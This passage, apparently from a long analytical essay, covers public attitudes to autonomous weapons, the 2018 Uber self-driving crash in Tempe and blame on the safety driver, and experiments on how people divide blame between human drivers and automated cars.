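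Feldman and colleagues also misplace that battle. They describe elephants crowded into a narrow space without their mahouts, doing more harm to their own side than to Alexander's, and they date this to his battle with the Persian king Darius in 331 BC. Arrian reports only about 15 elephants on Darius's side and no such scene, but every detail fits Arrian's account of the Hydaspes five years later. The warning about crowded elephants still holds. But they cite the Hydaspes separately as proof of how badly elephants could demoralise an enemy, so they probably present a single battle as both a success and a disaster. They also date the war dogs of Magnesia to 7 BC, where they probably mean the seventh century BC.

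*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, sets a stricter test. It argues that the ethical problem with AI weapons is insufficient predictability, because the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects. Whether a commander passes depends on how specific that foresight must be. Hasdrubal expected some elephants to run wild, or he would not have issued chisels, but he could not know which ones or when. If a general expectation is enough, he met the test, and so would a commander who knows a drone's error rate but cannot predict its next error. If he also had to foresee where the danger would arise, he would have had to keep elephants out of narrow spaces, and the modern commander would have to keep the drone away from places unlike those where it was tested.

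### What changes public support

When pollsters ask about autonomous weapons without further detail, most people oppose them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, from 2019, found 61% opposed to their use in war and 22% in favour. Among Americans, 52% were opposed and 24% in favour. In a 2025 Gallup poll, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Gallup asked about development and Ipsos about use, so the comparison doesn't prove that opposition has fallen.

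Opinion in the Gallup poll shifted when people supposed that another country was working on such weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports a similar pattern in surveys from 2018 and 2020, where average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for US national security. Alexander's successors similarly competed for elephants, each trying to build a stronger force than his rivals.

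Public support also depends on how effective the weapons are and whether they protect one's own troops. In a 2016 experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans became more supportive if they read that autonomous weapons worked better than the alternatives or would protect US soldiers. Charli Carpenter, whose own survey in 2013 had found majority opposition, objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that he had prompted people to think about usefulness and left out moral concerns, so he had measured what makes people set aside their initial moral views. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that he had left out a condition in which the weapons performed worse because her survey had already established the opposition. Both can be right, since people may object on principle and still accept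 the weapons when the benefit is large enough.

Later experiments varied the risk of hitting the wrong person. *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Most people initially preferred the remote-controlled drone, but support shifted quickly towards the autonomous one when it had even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying its target.

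*Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues) then compared respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) finds that moral conviction is common among Americans but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. So a campaign for a ban that relies on current polls could lose support if the weapons become more accurate.

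*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the broadest recent survey, asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) The wording may have raised these ratings, since a defensive system that attacks enemy units sounds more acceptable than a machine that hunts people.

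Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a favourable view of military force. Moral opposition to machines killing on their own had almost no relation to the average rating of all six uses, though it predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous one. Oddly, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. Alternatively, some respondents may tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise their scores for benefits, risks and support together.

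### Whom people blame for a wrongful killing

*Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019) reports an experiment in which Americans read about a military strike that killed civilians. The weapon's autonomy varied between versions. The more autonomous the weapon was, the less people approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. But the weapon's autonomy did not affect how much they blamed the commanders and operators.

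If people saw a responsibility gap, one would expect the opposite result. These readers apparently did not think the weapon's independence excused the people who sent it. One explanation, based on Alicke's idea of process control, is that the commander gave up some control when he chose the weapon, and people can blame him for that choice. Another is that readers hold a commander responsible for whatever happens under his command, in which case his control over the weapon would hardly matter.

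People do worry about accountability. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites a 2020 Ipsos survey in which about 53% of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. In the drone experiment, however, stating that the military leadership would be responsible for civilian deaths did not measurably raise support. Perhaps participants already assumed that somebody in charge would be to blame. Or they may have doubted that an army would punish its own officers, even if they held those officers fully to blame.

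### Where the comparison with elephants breaks down

Each elephant had its own temperament and driver. Fear could spread from one elephant to the next, but a trick that worked on a young animal might fail on an experienced one. If an army puts the same model in every drone, an enemy who finds one input that fools the model can fool every drone. Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models because of this risk. But a shared model is easier to correct, because engineers can send the same correction to every drone, whereas Antigonus had to accustom each elephant to pigs.

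A mahout sat on his elephant and could feel it begin to panic, but a person supervising a fast weapon from a distance may not notice an error before it fires. Some designs leave no opportunity to intervene. Israel's Harpy drone looks for enemy radar signals and dives into their source, and once it finds a target that matches its programming, the people who launched it can't call it off. Automated weapons have also harmed their own side, as panicked elephants did. The Patriot air defence system has several times mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, with fatal results.

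Enemies tampered with elephants too, but the raja's saboteurs had to get into Mahmud's camp to drug the water. An enemy may be able to alter a weapon's software from another country, long before the battle. The mahouts could also see at once that something was wrong with their animals and wait for the drug to wear off. A compromised drone may behave normally until it attacks its own side. Feldman and colleagues expect that the army would then have to withdraw and examine every weapon of that type.

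## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the blame on the safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. She could brake or steer at any time, so she was far better placed to intervene than someone supervising a weapon from a distance. Prosecutors eventually charged Vasquez but not Uber.

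### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had also investigated the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
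|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as "other", standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | |
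| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency but holds off braking | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; the software begins a plan to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered such pedestrians and were trained to watch for them.

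The car slowed from about 44 to 39 mph only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, according to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022). At an ordinary walking pace that takes about half a second, so even moderate braking a few seconds earlier would probably have saved her.

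### What Uber had switched off and cut back

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the driver time to take over, but the software didn't alert her during that second. After the wait, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually.

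The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, found on a closed course that a standard Volvo could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down significantly before hitting it.

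Because the Volvo's braking was disabled, the car depended on its safety driver. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away about a ninth of the time. The person with the laptop would have looked away more than a third of the time, but might have objected to a driver using her phone.

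Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at each driver, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's policy was to dismiss such drivers, but it dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Macrae adds that safety drivers couldn't halt testing over a safety concern, and that some reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible.

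### From the crash to the guilty plea

KTNV reports that Vasquez told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The car's video seemed to support this account, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than it looks in the video.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes an early interview in which Tempe's police chief said Uber "would likely not be at fault" and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, Vasquez. In June 2018, police reported that Vasquez had been streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

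The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. Polk (2019) explained in a letter that her office would decide only whether to bring charges. She found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (WAMC, 2019) and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Jones Day notes that Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber. She may have thought that Uber had committed no crime, or that she couldn't prove one. It is easier to prove that one driver was looking at her phone than to prove that decisions by many managers and engineers amounted to a crime.

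The NTSB published its findings eight months later. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the "probable cause", because her phone had distracted her. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against their inattention, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture
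- Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing

The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. But a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean the person most at fault. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg spread the criticism more widely, calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accusing Uber of complacency for removing the second person because testing was going well.

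In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison. Newsday (2023) reports that in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), so no civil jury had to divide responsibility between the company and the driver, as a jury later did in a case against Tesla.

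### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator. Elish developed the idea from two accidents that happened before the Tempe crash.

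In March 1979, workers clearing a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank remained full, they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

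A *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission identified systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that "human error" usually refers to the operators, not to the people who designed the control room or the managers who had known about the faulty pipe for weeks.

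Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the plane stalled. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose rose too steeply, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong.

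French investigators found several causes, including the design of the warnings and the pilots' training, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also blames the rules for certifying autopilots. Under these rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so officially only the pilot can have failed if the handover then goes badly.

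Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians quickly typed in a wrong series of commands. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

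After the Tempe crash, attention moved from Uber to the safety driver within days, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). Headlines and official statements show what people published, but readers may have judged the crash differently. Elish also chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common this pattern of blame is. Later experiments tested whether people blame operators too much.

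Her second claim, that blaming the operator protects the technology, only partly fits the Tempe case. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its test programme in the state.

### The case against Vasquez

The strongest objection to treating Vasquez as a moral crumple zone is that she had a great deal of control. She had a clear view of a lit road, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't see the water level. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

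Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels a third of a mile. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a show since 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so boredom with the drive wasn't why she started it. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she wasn't. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the show is circumstantial, but it is hard to explain otherwise.

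*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly when the car had detected Herzberg without alerting Vasquez, the safety driver. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it understates her role. Uber had told her to watch the road, not to wait for an alarm, and if she had been watching, she would not have needed to respond instantly.

On the path model, Vasquez had both the duty and the capacity to prevent the crash, so people who blame her are not making a mistake. But blaming her doesn't require them to blame Uber any less. Uber knew that some drivers used their phones, and preventing this would have been easier for the company than making every driver resist the temptation. The television show may also have drawn attention away from Uber. If Vasquez had spent the same five seconds looking at the company's tablet, as her job sometimes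 required, the outcome would have been the same, but people would probably have blamed the company more. This would fit Alicke's finding that people see a driver as more of a cause of an accident when his motive is discreditable.

### How long a person can keep watch

Even a conscientious driver may struggle to monitor a car that almost never needs help. The NTSB's review of earlier research describes "automation complacency", in which people monitor an automatic system poorly, typically because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and in studies of aviation crashes. People are less complacent in simple tasks. They are worse at detecting failures when a system fails less often, so making the car more reliable can make its safety driver less effective.

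Elish cites similar research showing that pilots tend to become less aware of what the plane is doing as automation increases, and that their skills fade with disuse. She adds that Google changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person.

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Even if nothing had gone wrong on any of those trips, they would be weak evidence that she could safely look away. If the car had a dangerous failure on one trip in 25, a driver would have about a 5% chance of completing 73 trips without seeing one. Uber could estimate the risk much better, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

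This research explains why a driver's mind would wander better than it explains why she would watch a television show. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also called her longest look down a "clear example of deliberate engagement" in distraction. Both descriptions could be right, if months of uneventful driving had convinced her that watching a show was safe. Uber checked its recordings too rarely for anyone to know how many other drivers did the same. If most of them did, the job itself was probably unreasonable, but if hardly any did, Vasquez deserves more of the blame.

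About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm warned Vasquez that the driving system was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. If an alarm had sounded when the sensors first detected Herzberg, an equally quick response might have prevented the crash. But the software had not yet identified Herzberg as a hazard, and if it sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't classify, drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

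Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat. It had found a way to keep the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, partly by changing the frequency of its own radars. A new camera system alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The system would probably have caught Vasquez early in her shift, but it couldn't detect a driver who was looking at the road and thinking about something else.

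## Experiments on crashes where a person and a car share control

When an automated car and the person supervising it both fail to prevent a crash, people usually blame the person more. Yet other experiments find that people judge automated cars more harshly than human drivers. These findings come from vignette experiments, in which researchers vary who was driving or who made the mistake. The Tempe crash can't show whether people blame operators in general, because Vasquez had apparently been watching a television show, a detail the experiments can leave out.

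### When one driver errs and when both do

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and five colleagues, 2020) reports five such studies. Most of their stories involve a car with a main driver, who does the driving, and a standby driver, who watches and can override the main driver. Either can be a person or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, drives while a person watches, whereas Toyota's Guardian can take over from a human driver in an emergency.

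In most of the studies, the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways:

- *Bad intervention.* The main driver is on a safe course, but the standby driver swerves into the pedestrian. Only the standby driver errs.
- *Missed intervention.* The main driver stays on course towards the pedestrian, and the standby driver doesn't swerve away. Both err.

In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online read one story of each kind. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. After a bad intervention, the driver who had erred scored about 83 and the other about 19, and it made little difference which was the machine. After a missed intervention, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine.

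This gap arose because people were more lenient towards a machine that shared the car with a person. A machine scored 68 when its partner was another machine. When its partner was a person who did the same thing, it scored 57 as the main driver and 53 as the standby. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 76, compared with 60 and 49 when it shared control.

The gap shrank in some of the later studies:

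| Study | Story | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short description | 17 points |
| 2 | Short description | 17 points |
| 3 | Car hits five people when it could have hit one | 4 points |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper article | 11 points |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper article, representative sample of 2,000 Americans | 3 points |

The last two studies used the same kind of story, so the smaller gap in the fifth probably reflects who took part. Awad and colleagues point out that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups in that study blamed the human more. But the subgroups overlap, since the same person can be a woman, a parent and a Democrat, so the 33 results are not independent.

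The data for the first two studies come from 2017, so coverage of the Tempe crash can't explain their results. Coverage of an earlier accident might have influenced them. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in May 2016 and killed its driver, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence that he had.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers had little liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed drivers for crashes. Regulation then forced carmakers to design cars that protected people in a crash. The concern is reasonable if people rate the human's blame 17 points higher than the machine's, but less so if the gap is 3 points, as in the representative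 sample, where the machine scored about 66 and the human about 69. A jury that divided damages in proportion to those ratings would make the manufacturer pay 49% of them.

### When the car hands over control

In Awad's stories the machine never signals the person to take over, but many real systems do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it doesn't recognise and signals its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes.

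The 250 participants all had driving licences, and twelve of them failed attention checks. Each participant received one of five versions, in which Robyn was watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading news articles, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and how able to take control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the crash, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

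Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. The regression estimates imply that they rated Robyn's ability to take over at roughly 75 when Robyn was attentive and roughly 40 when distracted. They still held a distracted Robyn somewhat more responsible than an attentive one, and they didn't shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer. Overall, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than Robyn's and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower.

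It made no measurable difference whether Robyn chose to look at a screen or had a wandering mind. This is surprising because Alicke's idea of process control suggests that people will be harsher on someone who loses control through a deliberate choice. But Beckers and colleagues aren't sure that participants properly considered the cause of the distraction, since participants gave similar reasons in both cases. How long the distraction lasted made no significant difference either, though this may be because of the wording. The holiday daydream was meant to last minutes, but in the published description Robyn's attention lapses for "a few seconds".

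Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use the car and was supposed to supervise it, and some referred to the owner's manual. Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable. They argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car, and that if using the automation reduces this ability, responsibility should move to the automation or its maker. However, a rating of 40 means participants thought Robyn had some chance of preventing the crash. They might have blamed Robyn less if the stories had included the fact that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines.

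In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), Joseph Avery tested this kind of judgment on people who could serve on American juries. In the main study, 30 people read 16 accident reports in which a car's AI system told the driver to take over and an accident followed. The reports varied in how often the driver normally took control, how difficult the conditions were and how long after the handover the accident happened. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning both equally.

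The average was 12.5, and all 16 reports averaged below 28. Two more groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI system's developers and with the company that created it, averaging 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. The results were therefore similar whether people compared the driver with the machine or with the people behind it. Another 35 people each read one report and answered questions about blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause. They mostly named the driver, regardless of which term the question used.

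Avery calls this "fumble bias", after a dropped ball in American football. But in some of the reports, the driver had been driving for half an hour or more before the accident. Blaming that driver isn't obviously a bias, because by then the car was much like an ordinary car. The reports in which the driver had been driving for only moments are better evidence of bias. The participants also read the reports alone, without the evidence, instructions and discussion that real jurors have.

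To test whether people blame anyone who receives a handover, Avery switched from cars to bail hearings. In the scenario, a judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, when about $5,000 was more usual, and researchers later suspected racial bias. The recommendation came from an AI system in one version and from a human expert in the other. The 130 participants put the fault at 38 on the same kind of scale when the AI system had advised the judge, and at 47, close to an equal split, when the human expert had advised the judge.

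In a separate group of 80, half the participants also read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. This moved the average from 38 to 49, which suggests that jury instructions could make a difference. But the participants had just read the research, and in a real trial the other side would dispute it. It is also unclear whether either result applies to cars, where people blamed the human much more to begin with.

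### Automated cars compared with human drivers

Other researchers have asked whether people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, used stories without shared control. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about self-driving cars. In one of the simple stories, the driver enters an empty roundabout and crashes into its centre. In another, the driver moves aside for an ambulance in light traffic but hits a signpost, causing a jam that delays the ambulance so long that the patient dies.

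In the first study, 198 people in Britain read six stories, set in either simple or complex conditions, and rated blame from 0 to 100. They blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, and blamed both more for mistakes in simple conditions. The second study, with 317 people and five stories, added unfamiliar situations. Average blame per story was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants again blamed the self-driving car more overall.

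The data support a weaker claim than Franklin and colleagues' conclusion that people blame automated cars more regardless of difficulty. In the second study, the result for simple situations was inconclusive, and only two of the five stories showed a significant difference in blame on their own. The difficulty of the situation had a much larger and more consistent effect than the type of driver.

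Participants thought mistakes were slightly more likely in the stories with machine drivers, which is evidence against the idea that people blame the machine because they expect it to drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to a higher standard even when they doubt that machines can meet it. Participants who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them more, which partly supports this, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

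A team led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University studied semi-autonomous cars, whose drivers must be ready to take control. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. This appears to contradict both Awad and Beckers, but it matches Awad's results for bad interventions if the automation in Liu's stories caused the crash. In Awad's bad interventions, people also blamed the machine that swerved much more than the person who had been driving safely.

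In an experiment by Longin and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023), participants gave a driver's AI assistant more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. They did not treat the human driver this way. They also insisted that the assistant was only a tool. Longin speculates that people apply looser standards to credit than to blame. If so, a low blame rating for a machine may not mean that people think it contributed little.

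### What a manual mode changes

Buyers of self-driving cars seem to want the option of driving themselves. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) reports a survey in which 97 Americans chose between two fully autonomous cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most chose the car with the manual mode, although the survey described the autonomous mode as much better at driving.

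Having a manual mode in a self-driving car can increase the blame its owner gets for a crash. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in several experiments. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a person who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car swerves into traffic and hits another car, and both drivers are badly hurt. Half the participants read that the car had a manual mode and that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The other half read that the car could only drive itself.

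Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so than when the car had no manual mode. The same pattern appeared in stories about robotic surgery, X-rays and investments. Arnestad and colleagues report that the effect occurs even when the person has no time or ability to take over.

They then asked 454 Americans about an autonomous car that injures a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the owner as more of a cause of the injury and were more inclined to imagine that the owner could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. Participants blamed the owner even when the story said that the AI system was less likely to err than a human. This could be rational, because someone can accept that a car is safer on average and still think the owner would have avoided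 this particular mistake.

Imagining a person at the wheel can also lead people to blame the manufacturer. PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023) presents research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on accidents in which the autonomous car was not at fault. When a driver runs a red light and hits a self-driving taxi that had right of way, the occupant's lack of control stands out to people, according to PAVE. They imagine the occupant driving and conclude that a person would have reacted better. They can then regard the car as defective and its maker as liable, even though the other driver caused the crash.

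The thought that human control might have prevented a crash may lead people to blame the owner if he could have taken over, or the manufacturer if the car gave him no way to do so. By adding a manual mode, a manufacturer may therefore reduce its share of the blame without making the car any safer, while the buyer pays more and takes more of the blame.

People can blame an occupant even when the car has no manual mode. *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared occupants of fully automated cars with taxi passengers, using Chinese and Korean participants. Neither drives, but participants held the occupants of the automated cars more responsible. The difference came from foreseeability rather than control, presumably because participants thought that someone who chooses to travel in an automated car should expect that it might fail.

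### Why the results conflict

The experiments used different crashes and asked different questions, so their results can't be compared directly:

| Experiment | Last chance to act | Who erred | Who was compared | How people rated blame | Who got more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, bad intervention | Standby driver | Standby driver | Person and machine in one car | Separately | Whichever erred |
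| Awad and colleagues, missed intervention | Standby driver | Both | Person and machine in one car | Separately | Person |
| Franklin and colleagues | Only driver | Only driver | Self-driving cars and human drivers in separate stories | One driver at a time | Self-driving car |
| Beckers and colleagues | Person, after a sudden request | Person failed to take over; car could not cope | Driver, car and maker | Separately | Driver |
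| Avery, car studies | Person, after a handover | Left to the reader | Driver and AI system, developers or company | Shared out on one scale | Driver |
| Arnestad and colleagues, 2035 car | Owner, if there was a manual mode | Car | Owner and maker | Separately | Maker, but by less with a manual mode |

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different driving arrangements. Franklin's self-driving car had no human partner to share the blame. Awad also found that people blamed a machine heavily when it drove alone and less when a person shared control. A machine can therefore get more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less than a human when they drive together.

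Having the last chance to prevent a crash can't by itself explain much about whom people blame. Awad's missed-intervention cases are a test of this because both drivers err, but the standby driver acts last. Across the five studies, the effect of being the standby driver ranged from 7 points less blame to 2 points more.

How participants rate blame matters more. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* studied AI systems outside driving. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, seeing an AI system as having a humanlike mind reduced the company's blame when participants had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Avery's single scale has the same limitation as dividing blame, because a participant can't blame both sides heavily.

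Even so, the scale can't account for most of Avery's result. If people had divided the blame in proportion to the ratings in Awad's first study, the machine would have received about 44 points out of 100. Avery's participants gave it 12 or 13. Beckers used separate scales, as Awad did, but found a far larger gap between driver and car.

The handover is a better explanation. In Awad's missed interventions, the car makes a fatal mistake, whereas in the stories by Beckers and Avery, it reaches its limits and signals the driver to take over. A reader can therefore reasonably think that the car worked as it should and the driver failed. Elish criticised this kind of reasoning in the rules for certifying autopilots.

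The data therefore best support the view that people mainly blame whoever failed to do the job the story gave them. This fits Awad's results for bad interventions, where participants blamed the driver who erred 64 points more than the one who didn't. It also explains why Arnestad's participants held the manufacturer more liable, since the owner of a fully autonomous car had no duty to watch the road. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people similarly shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker if the occupant could not override it.

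In the path model, these stories differ in the driver's obligation as well as the driver's capacity. Beckers reduced Robyn's capacity but not the obligation, and people still blamed Robyn. However, this explanation relies on comparing experiments that also differed in their participants, scales and crashes. A more direct test would give every car a manual mode and change only whether the owner had agreed to supervise the car.

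Duty doesn't explain why people blame the human slightly more when both drivers fail at their jobs. Avery attributes the difference to moral capacity, because people may hesitate to fault something that can't understand right and wrong. In the bail study, participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI system's at 18, and decision-makers with higher ratings tended to receive more fault. But this is only a correlation, and setting bail is more obviously a moral decision than steering a car. Awad and colleagues leave the explanation open, adding that participants who blamed the machine may have meant that its maker deserved punishment, or only that the machine caused the death, as one might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

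### Whether experience changes the pattern

Most of these studies were done when few people had ridden in such cars. Of the 250 people in Beckers's sample, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and 64 had rarely done so. They had to imagine supervising one, and many may have pictured ordinary driving with less work. Beckers and colleagues expect that opinions may change as more people use these cars.

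Experience with automated cars could make people blame Robyn more or less. Someone who has noticed her own attention drifting after an hour of automated driving may be more forgiving. Someone who has taken over smoothly a hundred times may be less forgiving, even if none of those occasions was an emergency. Passengers in driverless taxis have a different experience, because they get used to never having to do anything.

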